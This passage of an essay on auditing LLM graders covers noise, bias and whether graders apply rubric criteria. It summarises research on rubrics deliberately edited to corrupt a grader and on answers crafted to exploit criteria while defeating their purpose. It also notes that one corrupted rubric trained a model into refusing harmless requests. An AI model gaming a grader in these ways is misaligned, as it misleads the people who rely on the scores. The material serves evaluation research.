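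The objection that a rubric has no legislature is harder to answer. Courts fill gaps in a statute by looking to its purpose, but a rubric may be a few lines that one person wrote in an afternoon. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that legal methods of interpretation could help resolve ambiguities in the written principles developers give AI systems, and the same methods could help with a rubric. For example, "correct starting dose" should mean correct for this patient, because the rubric exists to judge advice to this patient.

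The purpose of a statute is not always clear either. Sales observes that Parliament will usually not have had automated decisions in mind when it listed the factors an official must consider, so courts will have to work out why it listed them. An auditor's reading of a rubric is not binding as a court's reading of a statute is, so where fair-minded readers could disagree about whether a feature is relevant, the auditor should treat it as permitted. The audit will then miss some bad verdicts, but it will avoid blaming the grader for vagueness in the rubric.

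A third objection is that "taking into account" describes something people do. Williams points out that machine learning works by statistical inference, so a system that uses a factor has not identified it as relevant in the way a person would. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025) lists as an open question whether administrative decision-making requires human cognition. An auditor can avoid the question by defining reliance as cause and effect. A grader relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes the verdict more often than rerunning the grader on the same input does. The definition also covers features the grader is required to consider. If the auditor changes the dose from 12.5 mg to 125 mg and the verdict on criterion 2 stays the same, the grader has not taken the dose into account in any useful sense.

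The definition does not capture the distinction in *Tesco* between giving a relevant matter no weight and forgetting about it, because an experiment would find no effect in either case. This matters little for criterion 2, since a grader has no authority to give the dose zero weight, but it matters more for "overall quality", where an auditor cannot tell a deliberate judgement from an oversight.

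Finally, courts usually review single decisions, while experiments report averages, which can hide changes in individual results. If adding bullet points to 100 applications turns ten fails into passes and ten passes into fails, the pass rate stays the same even though 20 people get a different result. A bias across thousands of essays also doesn't prove that it affected a particular pupil's mark. For an individual complaint, the auditor should edit that pupil's essay and grade both versions repeatedly.

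Sales asks whether someone who challenges an automated decision will have to prove that the entire system is flawed, which would be a much heavier burden. *The Inscrutable Code?* (2025) proposes making algorithmic audits part of the duty of candour, which requires public bodies to give the court a full account of the relevant facts. A judge would then have evidence about the system as well as the single decision, but the claimant would still need to connect the two.

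## How can you find out what moved a grader's verdict?

The most direct method is the counterfactual edit: change one feature of an answer, keep everything else the same, and grade both versions. An auditor could test whether length affects the grading of the blood-pressure answer like this:

1. Choose a feature that no criterion covers, in this case length.
2. Change only that feature. Adding the sentence "Many people have questions about their blood pressure tablets" makes the answer longer without adding any advice.
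3. Check that the true answer to every criterion stays the same. The padded version should still meet criteria 1 and 2 and fail criterion 3. If the new sentence told the patient to take those questions to the prescriber, a pass on criterion 3 would be correct, and the pair would be useless as a test of length.
4. Grade each version separately, with the same model, prompt and settings.
5. Compare the verdicts across many answers, because a single changed verdict could be chance.

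*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias in much the same way, as a systematic difference in score between two inputs that differ only in surface features that don't affect meaning. In its tests, a language model adds a few explanatory or transitional phrases to test length, or a plausible academic-style citation to test authority. Whether such an edit passes step 3 depends on the rubric. An invented citation is irrelevant to whether a dose is correct, but it could matter to a criterion that requires evidence.

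### Measuring the effect

Take *s*(*xᵢ*) and *s*(*xᵢ′*) again as the scores of answer *i* before and after the edit, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. For *n* answers:

average score shift = (1/*n*) Σ [*s*(*xᵢ′*) − *s*(*xᵢ*)]

flip rate = (1/*n*) Σ **1**[*s*(*xᵢ′*) ≠ *s*(*xᵢ*)]

The term **1**[...] equals 1 if the two scores differ and 0 if they match, so the flip rate is the share of answers whose verdict changed. The flip rate counts both gains and losses, which cancel out in the average shift.

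When the score is a number on a scale, the size of each change matters too. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore also report the average change regardless of direction. When they listed the descriptions of a five-point scale from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, GPT-4o changed its score for 20–24% of answers, depending on the dataset. The average change across all answers was 0.21 to 0.29 points. These figures include any changes that regrading with the original list would have produced.

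### A worked example

Suppose a grader applies one criterion to 200 answers and passes 120 of them. An auditor pads every answer with sentences that add no content, and the grader now passes 132:

| | Padded version passes | Padded version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passes | 112 | 8 | 120 |
| Original fails | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The pass rate rose 6 points, from 60% to 66%. To check whether this could be luck, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which is based only on the 28 answers whose verdict flipped, not the 172 whose verdict stayed the same. If padding favoured neither result, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 20 to 8 would occur about 3.6% of the time (exact two-sided *p* ≈ 0.036).

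That is fairly good evidence that padding raises the pass rate, but the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11 percentage points. The evidence would be weaker if the auditor had tested ten features and reported only this one, because ten independent tests of features with no effect have a 40% chance of producing at least one *p*-value below 0.05.

The auditor then regrades the 200 original answers without changing anything. Five fails become passes and five passes become fails. These ten flips are rerun noise, so about 10 of the 28 flips would probably have happened without padding. That leaves 18, or 9% of the answers, as a rough estimate of the extra flips that padding caused. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, call this difference the excess flip rate. The auditor cannot tell from it which answers flipped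 because of padding. One regrading also measures noise imprecisely, since ten flips in 200 could come from a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

With padding, 28 answers got a different verdict: 20 went from fail to pass and eight from pass to fail, a net gain of 12 passes. Rerun noise alone would account for about ten of those changes, but it went equally in both directions, so it does not explain the net gain. Subtracting five changes from each direction leaves 15 answers that padding helped and three that it hurt, and the three could easily be chance.

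### How often do verdicts change on their own?

Subtracting noise can reverse a comparison between graders. Weng and colleagues asked graders whether an AI agent's recorded actions were safe under a written policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. They edited the rubric rather than the item, but the same subtraction applies. GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts after the rewording, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 4%. When the policy stayed the same, GPT-5.4-mini still changed 6.8% of its verdicts, compared with 0.7% for Haiku. Subtracting these rates leaves an excess flip rate of 1.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, which was not statistically significant, and 3.6 percentage points for Haiku.

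An auditor also needs a rule for replies that a program cannot read. Gemini 3 Flash produced many of these in the same study, and its excess flip rate was 7.6% with them excluded and 26.6% with each counted as a flip.

Many developers try to remove noise by setting the grader's temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely next word instead of sampling. This reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four graders ten times each at temperature zero on the same pairs of answers. The chance that two runs disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. One possible cause is tiny rounding differences when a cloud service processes several requests together, though Ayyagari did not test this.

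The noise was concentrated in a minority of comparisons, probably the close calls. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. For the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Most of this noise averaged out over hundreds of prompts, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. The noise is therefore less of a concern for a leaderboard than for a pupil whose essay is near the pass mark.

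Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs reduces the noise, but it may require many runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) graded 29 pairs of answers 50 times each with two small OpenAI models. On average, the majority needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. The main runs used the default temperature, and the pairs were deliberately close, so easier items should need fewer runs.

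Published flip rates are not always comparable. Ayyagari reports the chance that two runs disagree, as in the worked example, while Yagubyan reports the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. If a grader passes an answer in eight of ten runs, the flip rate is 36% by Ayyagari's definition and 20% by Yagubyan's.

Averaging more runs of a grader does not reduce its bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a preregistered study of essay scoring in which nine of the 12 graders were consistent enough to meet a reliability threshold of 0.80 with a single run. But their scores were wrong in a direction that differed by grader, and averaging more runs only gave a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

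### Why clean edits are hard

A model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct its spelling, soften its tone or add a warning, and any of these could change the verdict. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by changing whether film reviews began with a vowel, which should not matter. They tested a reward model, which rates a response's quality with a single number, usually to help train other models. They put typos only into reviews that began with a vowel. When they told GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel, it also corrected the typos.

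One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. The rewrite began "Great to see some" and scored −5.6. It removed both the opening vowel and the typos. The typos more likely caused the 2-point difference, but a simple comparison of the scores would attribute it to the vowel.

The researchers fixed this by rewriting the rewrite to restore the original feature, then comparing the two rewrites. The second rewrite began "It was great to see", had no typos, and scored −5.6, the same as the first. The estimated effect of the vowel is now zero, as it should be.

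Let *r*₁(*x*) be a rewrite that gives an answer the feature and *r*₀(*x*) one that takes it away. The estimated effect on a single answer is:

- if the original has the feature: *s*(*r*₁(*r*₀(*x*))) − *s*(*r*₀(*x*))
- if the original lacks it: *s*(*r*₁(*x*)) − *s*(*r*₀(*r*₁(*x*)))

Averaging over all the answers gives the overall effect. Reporting the two groups separately is also useful, because adding a feature to answers that lack it may have a different effect from removing it from answers that have it.

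As the researchers increased the share of misspelt words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it. Results for working reward models suggest that the problem matters in practice, since comparing the average scores of long and short responses gave a much larger effect of length than comparing two rewrites did. The method is also cheap, at about $60 for both sets of rewrites of 25,000 reviews.

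This method depends on two assumptions, however. The first is that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions. If a model tends to add "speak to your doctor" when it lengthens an answer and to cut the phrase when it shortens one, the two rewrites differ in advice as well as length. The unwanted change then doesn't cancel, and the true answer to criterion 3 may have changed too. The second is that the unwanted changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. This is harder to satisfy with pass-or-fail verdicts, because correcting typos can't raise the score of an answer that already passes.

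Some features are easier to isolate than others. Changing a fact about a person, as the JudiFair benchmark does with court cases, may take only a few words. Length is harder to isolate because someone has to write the padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to pad answers, and acknowledges that this may mix the effect of length with the effect of poor filler. It therefore also tests shortened answers, which contain no filler but can lose something that a criterion requires.

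### Checking edits by hand

People still need to check the edits, because comparing two rewrites doesn't help if an edit has changed the true answer to a criterion. Weng and colleagues had three annotators compare each reworded policy with the original on six points, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it allowed. They accepted a rewording only if all three annotators agreed that it matched the original on all six. On the first attempt 97% passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

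An auditor of a rubric grader can do something similar by asking people to mark both versions on each criterion without telling them which is the original. With 200 answers and three criteria, each person makes 1,200 judgements. They should finish before anyone sees the grader's verdicts, or they may be tempted to find fault with the pairs that give awkward results. Hand checks matter just as much when an edit is meant to change the right verdict, which is why Bagaria and colleagues inspected their reversed answers.

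The checks can be no better than the criterion they apply. In the Japanese health study, pairs of physicians disagreed on about a quarter of the items they both reviewed. If checkers disagree about whether the original meets the criterion, the auditor should set aside both the original and its edited version, because nobody can say that the edit left the true answer unchanged.

### Position swaps and panels of graders

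When a grader compares two answers, an auditor can test whether their order affects the verdict by swapping them. This is the cleanest counterfactual edit because the wording of both answers stays the same. For a grader that scores one answer at a time, the nearest equivalent is to reorder the criteria or, as Xu and colleagues did, the points on the scale.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, combined position swaps with repeated grading to show that a grader can be both consistent and biased. They tested 21 graders on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences, and showed each pair in both orders. A grader unaffected by position would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time, yet its reliability on regrading was 0.992, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of an even split.

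An overall figure still doesn't show which verdicts are unsafe. Ba, Mancenido and Pan addressed this in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (October 2026) for panels of graders that decide by majority vote. For two of their benchmarks, five models graded each pair of answers under six conditions, combining two answer orders with three versions of the instructions (standard, strict, and one that told the grader to check the facts first). For a third benchmark, drawn from real conversations, they had verdicts from 17 models in both orders.

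They combined three warning signs into a risk score for each item:

- the panel's average preference is close to 50–50;
- individual graders are unsure, or their confidence doesn't fit what the other graders' responses predict;
- preferences move when the order or the instructions change.

The risk score can be computed without correct answers, so an auditor could use it to decide which verdicts a person should review. On the real conversations, the majority disagreed with the human preference in 34% of cases. Among the half of items with the lowest risk scores, this fell to 20%.

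The graders on a panel could all agree and still be wrong. In one example, every grader chose the answer that people had rejected, and the item was among the most sensitive to a change of order. The researchers also compared items on which the same graders had voted the same way. When one majority verdict was wrong and the other was right, the score ranked the wrong one as riskier about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score is useful for choosing which verdicts to review, but it would miss many errors.

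The study does not show that irrelevant features caused those errors. Strict instructions can properly change a verdict, so a grader that responds to them may be working correctly. The design also lacked identical reruns in each condition, which would have separated noise from the effect of the change.

Rewording the question is another way to repeat a judgement. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the grader six paraphrases of each criterion, which they had checked themselves, and averaged its yes-or-no verdicts. An average near 0 or 1 indicates a firm verdict, while an average near 0.5 indicates uncertainty. The researchers expect criteria about format to produce firmer verdicts than criteria about tone, and they give uncertain verdicts less weight in the total score. But this check, like rerunning, can miss a consistent bias.

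### Regression on natural data

An auditor can't edit some features, such as which model wrote an answer, while keeping the same text, although the auditor can change the name on the answer. To study such features, researchers can instead collect answers as they are and use regression to compare those of similar quality.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did this to measure self-preference. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then graded the answers, and three trained people rated each answer on the same scales. In simplified form, their equation for one grader is:

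grader's score = *α* + *β* × human score + *γ* × own answer + error

"Own answer" is 1 if the grader wrote the answer and 0 if another model did. The coefficient *β* shows how closely the grader follows the human ratings, and *γ* is the extra score it gives its own answers when the human rating is the same. In the paper's illustration, *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25, so if two answers both have a human rating of 0.5, the grader gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other model's. Without the human ratings, a grader that wrote better answers than other models would look biased for correctly scoring its own higher.

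Replacing "own answer" with the number of words turns this into a test for length. Some leaderboards use a similar idea to calculate length-controlled win rates, which estimate how a model would do if its answers were as long as its rival's. Regression can also examine several features at once, and it uses answers as people or models wrote them, which avoids the artificial filler that an edit may introduce.

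The regression cannot prove that a feature caused a higher score, because the human ratings may miss some differences in quality. If long answers are more complete and the grader notices this more often than the raters do, the regression will attribute part of the credit for completeness to length. Noisy ratings have a similar effect, because adjusting for them removes only part of the real difference in quality. This matters in practice, since the raters in *Play Favorites* averaged only 0.28 on a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. All three still gave the same rating 81% of the time, because most ratings were high. If the raters also favour long answers, however, adjusting for their ratings will hide part of the grader's bias.

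A correlation that isn't adjusted for quality shows even less. *Reliability without Validity* reports almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of its 21 graders. But a grader could favour longer answers and still show no correlation if the longer answers in the set were worse. *CARE* (2026) looks for hidden influences shared by several graders and compares them with features such as length and formatting. It does not claim that its correlations establish a cause.

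### Criteria that a program can check

A third design uses criteria with a definite answer, so it doesn't need human ratings. A short program can check whether an answer contains "12.5 mg", has fewer than 150 words or uses at most three bullet points. The auditor then knows which verdicts are wrong and can check whether errors are more common when an irrelevant feature is present. Suppose 100 answers lack the required dose, half of them long and half short, and the grader passes ten of the long ones and two of the short ones. All 12 passes are wrong, and the difference between the two groups suggests that length influenced the grader.

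Testing graders on questions with known correct answers can reveal weaknesses that don't show up when they are compared with human preferences. Norman and colleagues compared their graders on MT-Bench, whose labels record human preferences, and on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct. After adjusting for chance agreement, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 scored similarly on MT-Bench (0.451 and 0.489), but on JudgeBench GPT-4o scored 0.309 and Opus scored 0.875.

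The errors alone don't show what caused them. The ten long answers may have misled the grader because they mentioned several other doses, not because they were long. Padding the short answers would help to settle this, because the program can confirm that the dose is still missing. Padding the answers and checking them with the program gives strong evidence, but only for simple criteria. A grader that finds a dose correctly in every answer may still rely on length when it decides whether the advice is clear.

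| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edit | Whether changing a feature changes the verdict | Whether the edit changed anything else |
| Regression on natural data | Whether a feature goes with higher scores among answers that people rate equally | Whether the feature is the cause |
| Criteria a program can check | Which verdicts are wrong | Why they are wrong, and how the grader handles criteria that need judgement |
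| Position swap | Whether order changes the verdict | The effect of every other feature |
| Regrading without changes | How much noise there is | Whether the grader has a consistent bias |

### Why a null result does not clear a grader

Suppose 14 fails in the worked example had become passes and 14 passes had become fails. The average shift would be zero, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to +5 points, so a modest bias could have gone undetected. The flip rate would be 14%, compared with 5% from rerun noise, which would also suggest that effects in opposite directions were cancelling out.

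The choice of items can also hide an effect. In a small trial, Ayyagari swapped the order of answers from a stronger and a weaker Gemini model, and the same model won every run. The difference in quality may have been too large for order to matter, and Ayyagari cautions that the result may not hold for closely matched models. High scores cause a similar problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the answers on MT-Bench an average of 9.58 out of 10, which leaves almost no room for padding to raise a score.

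A result may not carry over to another set of items or another rubric either. GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate of 1.1% combined a statistically significant 3.2% on one set of agent records with −2.9% on another. Of the four small models that Weng and colleagues tested, it was the least affected by rewording under the main policy but the most affected under a different one.

A test of one feature provides no evidence about the others. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee, GPT-5.4-mini changed 10.5% of its verdicts, the most of the four models, though much of this may be rerun noise. Features can also interact, so a grader might ignore padding in plain prose but reward it in a bulleted list. An auditor who finds no effect should therefore report the feature tested, the size of the edit, the items, the rubric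 and the smallest effect the test could reliably have detected.

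## Do graders apply the criterion in front of them?

In *Peko-Wallsend*, the minister failed to consider something he was required to consider, and a grader can make the same mistake. It may ignore length, tone and layout and still pass an answer without checking whether the dose is right.

An auditor can test this by changing either the answer or the criterion in a way that should change the verdict, then checking whether it does. Bagaria and colleagues tried both in September 2026, after a first experiment that left out the answer.

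### Predicting verdicts without the answer

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct graded four small models' answers to HealthBench conversations. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to predict each verdict from the wording of the criterion, without access to the conversation or the answer.

The grader still did much better than chance. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails, was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Always predicting "fail" would score 0.5. The recall figures in the same results, 0.70 to 0.80, appear to measure the same thing, so the true balanced accuracy may be somewhat lower. The results were similar on criteria for research questions from the ResearchRubrics benchmark.

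Bagaria and colleagues take this as a sign that a criterion's wording may affect the verdict independently of the answer. A simpler explanation is that some criteria are harder to meet. Suppose 90% of a model's answers about blood pressure name a suitable drug class (criterion 1), but only 20% tell the patient to consult the prescriber (criterion 3). Someone who knew only those rates could predict a pass on criterion 1 and a fail on criterion 3 and be right 85% of the time, even if the grader never made a mistake. The criteria that answers failed in the study were longer on average, which hints at this explanation because a longer criterion usually requires more.

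Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would help settle the question. If it predicted them equally well, the pattern would probably come from the answers, not the grader.

### Reversing the answer, then the criterion

The researchers recognised that difficulty might explain the result, so they ran two reversal tests. For the first, Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote two answers for each of 500 criteria, one to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The researchers inspected the answers by hand, and Qwen graded both answers in each of 493 valid pairs:

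| Qwen's verdicts | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the satisfying answer, failed the violating one | 186 | 37.7% |
| Failed the satisfying answer, passed the violating one | 88 | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 112 | 22.7% |

Qwen passed 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. It gave the correct pair of verdicts 37.7% of the time, which is better than the 25% expected from tossing a coin but still poor.

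The counts are not evidence that the wording of the criterion decided the verdicts, though. If it had, the two answers in a pair would usually have received the same verdict. The verdicts matched in 44% of pairs, slightly less than the 48% expected if they were unrelated (0.59 × 0.40 for two passes, plus 0.41 × 0.60 for two fails).

More likely causes are noise in the grading and faulty answers that the hand check missed, especially for the 88 pairs that Qwen got backwards. The models ran at temperature 1.0, and the study doesn't report regrading any unchanged answers.

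The second test kept the answer and reversed the criterion. It used 1,000 conversations with answers from two models, Gemma and LLaMA, and Mistral again wrote the reversals. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's.

Bagaria and colleagues count every unchanged verdict as a failure by the grader. That is too strict, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. The blood-pressure answer, which never mentions the prescriber, fails both "tells the patient to consult the prescriber" and "tells the patient not to consult the prescriber". The verdict has to change only if the new criterion is a strict negation, such as "does not tell the patient to consult the prescriber".

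Nearly all the unchanged verdicts fit this pattern. Qwen failed the answer under both versions of the criterion in 824 of 832 unchanged cases for Gemma and 646 of 677 for LLaMA. In the remaining eight cases for Gemma and 31 for LLaMA, it passed the answer under both a criterion and its opposite, which cannot be right. The paper doesn't report how many of the reversals were strict negations, so the double fails could include hundreds of errors or very few.

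The answer reversal is better evidence that a grader failed to apply its criteria, but it concerns a small model from 2024.

### Stronger graders follow a changed rubric

Weng and colleagues ran something close to a criterion reversal on stronger graders. They gave each grader a strict safety policy and then a lenient one covering the same risks. Under the strict policy, any violation made an AI agent's actions unsafe, while the lenient one required a clear and significant violation. Verdicts should therefore move from unsafe to safe when the lenient policy replaces the strict one.

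Almost all the changes went in the expected direction. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest of the five graders, changed 118 of its 200 verdicts, all in that direction. The four smaller models changed 398 verdicts between them, all but one in that direction. By comparison, about a third of Qwen's reversals in the answer test went the wrong way.

This test checks the direction of the changes but not whether the right verdicts changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 32% of its verdicts and DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 70.5%, so the graders probably used different thresholds for how serious a violation had to be under one or both policies.

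Weng and colleagues paired this test with their rewordings because a grader that ignored the policy would never change its verdicts when the policy was reworded, and so would look perfect on the rewordings alone. GPT-5.6-sol did well on both tests. It responded to the change in strictness, and the rewordings flipped no more verdicts than rerunning the grader did.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three current Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) grade 72 reports about security weaknesses in invented cloud computing systems. The researchers had planted the weaknesses, so they knew that 24 reports were correct and 48 were flawed. A report passed only if it met every criterion.

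When the researchers asked Sonnet for an overall verdict without a rubric, it passed every report that had missed a planted weakness. With six hand-written criteria for each system, it caught all the flawed reports and passed 95.8% of the correct ones. With 12 criteria that Opus had written, it again caught all the flawed reports but passed only 4.2% of the correct ones. Replacing Sonnet with Haiku or Opus changed these pass rates by only a few points.

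A grader that ignored the criteria could not have produced these results. Nearly every Opus criterion on which a correct report failed required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Sonnet failed the report because it lacked that recommendation. In legal terms, Sonnet was like an official who followed a faulty policy.

The evidence is limited because the reports were synthetic and all the graders came from one company. The researchers also knew the right result for each report but not for each criterion, so Sonnet could have failed some flawed reports for the wrong reason. In a later check, the three graders gave the same answer on at least 97% of 4,806 individual criteria, but models from one family may share mistakes.

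### The same criterion, presented differently

Graders that respond to the meaning of a rubric may also respond to its presentation. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales, so that "excellent" was 1 instead of 5. A grader that goes by the descriptions should give the opposite number. They converted the reversed scores back, measured how often these matched the originals, and compared that rate with how often two ordinary runs matched each other.

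Reversing the scale reduced agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven graders and five benchmarks. The drop varied widely. On a set of news summaries, GPT-5.4 gave the same score 86% of the time on an ordinary rerun and 82% after the reversal, while GPT-4o-mini's agreement fell from 90% to 65%. GPT-5.4's agreement fell further, by 15.5 points, on a benchmark with a ten-point scale.

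Some of this may come from slips with an unfamiliar scale, which people make too. Yes-or-no criteria have no numbers to reverse, so the finding matters mainly for rubrics with numbered levels.

The type of criterion also seemed to matter. For six of the seven graders, the reversal had the least effect on judgments of whether a summary was consistent with its source, and more effect on judgments of coherence and relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a grader is steadier when it can check an answer against something outside the criterion. They offer this as a hypothesis because safety was among the most affected criteria, even though its standards were fairly explicit.

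In their work on scoring bias, Li and colleagues changed the score labels as well as the order of the score descriptions. Using letter grades instead of 1 to 5 changed 18–20% of GPT-4o's scores, and Roman numerals changed 16–23%. Qwen3-8B was less stable, and listing the descriptions from 5 down to 1 changed 46% of its scores on one benchmark. These figures, too, include changes that would occur if the same prompt were rerun.

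These changes did not always make the scores worse. On the same benchmark, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores rose from 0.567 to 0.584 when the descriptions ran from 5 down to 1. A changed verdict shows that presentation affected the grader, but not which verdict was right.

Adding a reference answer, an example with its score attached, had a larger effect. An example worth full marks changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores. This is not necessarily a bias, because the example shows the grader what a good answer contains, and scores given with a full-mark example were among the closest to human scores. Examples worth between 1 and 4 were more troubling, because several graders tended to give the answer under review the same score as the example.

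The order of a long policy can also affect verdicts. When Weng and colleagues moved exceptions from the middle of a policy to the front without changing their content, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 9.1% of its verdicts beyond rerun noise. One remedy is to convert the rubric into a fixed scoring specification before grading. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), this kept GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the correct scores fairly steady when the criteria were reordered or paraphrased, while agreement tended to shift more with methods that relied on the raw rubric.

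### When following the rubric gives the wrong result

A grader that follows its criteria closely will also follow bad ones. Asgari and colleagues found this with RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators had marked whether answers were faithful to their sources. Sonnet passed 81% of the faithful answers without a rubric, but 41% when given ten generic criteria that Opus had written. One criterion ruled out conclusions that went beyond what the source directly supported, but answering a question from several passages often requires small inferences, which the annotators had accepted.

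Requiring an answer to pass every criterion made this worse. If each of ten criteria wrongly fails 5% of good answers, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of good answers pass all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Each criterion would still look reasonable to someone checking them one at a time. When Sonnet read the same ten criteria as a paragraph and gave one overall verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful answers.

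Validation can miss a bad rubric, even one edited on purpose to cause errors. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026), Ding, Pang and colleagues searched for natural-looking edits that kept accuracy on a validation set but reduced it on a different dataset. The grader, Qwen3-14B, chose the less harmful of two responses, and accuracy meant agreement with human choices. In the worst case, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the validation set but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the other dataset, where guessing would score about 50%.

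Ordinary rubric editing is unlikely to lower accuracy this much. On the same pair of datasets, rewriting the rubric without any feedback left accuracy at 80.2%, and improving it for the validation set alone raised accuracy to 85.0%. On the other three pairs, the deliberate edits lowered accuracy by 4.6 to 9.5 points.

The harmful rubrics were hard to spot. In blind comparisons, people and language models tended to prefer them to the originals. Taking a majority vote of three graders recovered only 2.2 of the 27.9 points lost, which makes sense if all three were following the same misleading instructions. Under one altered rubric, refusing to engage counted as the safest response, and a model trained on the resulting verdicts began refusing harmless requests.

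An answer can also score well on an unaltered criterion while defeating its purpose. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, give the example of a customer-service rubric that rewards answers for being helpful, factual and clear. A fluent answer might score well even if it invents a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30. To measure the problem, they had one model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose, and DeepSeek-V3 scored them out of ten. Another model, which did not see the scores, checked whether each high-scoring answer defeated the criterion's purpose.

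An attempt succeeded if the answer scored at least 7 and the checker confirmed the fault. With the original criteria, 46.4% of attempts succeeded. The researchers then rewrote criteria to close the loopholes, for example by stating what should earn no credit or capping the score for answers with a particular fault, and the success rate fell to 36.0%.

Both figures are rough, because people agreed with the checking model on only 72.7% of the answers it had labelled as exploits. They also come from deliberate attempts to fool the grader, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary answers fool it. They matter more in training, where a model that learns from its scores may find the same loopholes.

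Roy and colleagues also found that agreement between graders is a poor guide to whether a rubric is easy to exploit. Of the rubric sources they compared, the one with the lowest agreement (0.319, where 1 is perfect) also had the lowest success rate for attempts to exploit it, at 29.7%. Another had agreement of 0.558 and a success rate of 51.7%.

### Which criteria decide the result?

When a rubric gives bad results, its author needs to know which criterion to change. Counting how many answers fail each criterion is misleading, because the same answer may fail several. Asgari and colleagues divide the responsibility among the criteria using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors.

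Suppose an answer has to meet every criterion and fails *m* of them. Imagine adding the criteria to an empty rubric in random order. The result changes from pass to fail when the first of those *m* criteria arrives, and each is equally likely to be first. So:

share of criterion *j* = 1/*m* if the answer fails criterion *j*, and 0 otherwise

A criterion's share counts as credit when the answer is bad and as blame when the answer is good. For example, suppose one bad answer under the blood-pressure rubric has the wrong dose, and another has the wrong dose and doesn't mention the prescriber. Criterion 2 (dose) gets 1 + ½ = 1.5 points of credit, and criterion 3 (prescriber) gets ½. If a good answer fails only criterion 3, that criterion also gets one point of blame.

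Removing criterion 2 would let the first bad answer pass. Asgari and colleagues call this a unique catch, which corresponds to materiality in the legal test. Removing criterion 3 would not change the result for either bad answer.

The method takes the grader's verdicts as given, so a criterion can earn credit when the grader fails a bad answer for the wrong reason. It also assumes that the verdict on one criterion doesn't depend on which others are in the rubric. That seems reasonable here, because putting the same criterion in a shorter or longer list changed 2.1–3.5% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the grader did.

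The researchers used these scores to study how models revise rubrics. They asked Opus to review the hand-written criteria for ambiguity and gaps four times in a row. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one trial and 11.1% in another, largely because Opus had added requirements that reports recommend fixes. Across 12 series of revisions, the three Claude models deleted 186 criteria. Of these, 78 had a unique catch and only two had any blame, so the models were mostly removing criteria that worked.

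Examples labelled with the right result improved Opus's rubric far more than self-review did. The first draft of the rubric passed 5.6% of correct reports, and three rounds of self-review left that figure unchanged. After Opus saw 36 labelled reports and revised the draft once, the figure rose to more than 80%, and the rubric still caught all the flawed reports it had caught before. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) similarly found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made graders agree more with each other but not with people.

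The labels also need to cover rare faults. One criterion was whether a report had mentioned every other real weakness, and each system had only one labelled report that tested it. When the researchers held that report out to test their safeguards, the criterion appeared to catch nothing that the others missed, and a rule based on credit alone let the models delete it. The rule worked better when combined with a ban on automated changes to criteria that came from people or from labelled examples. Together they kept nine of ten series of revisions within five points of their starting quality.

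## Do longer answers score higher than the criteria justify?

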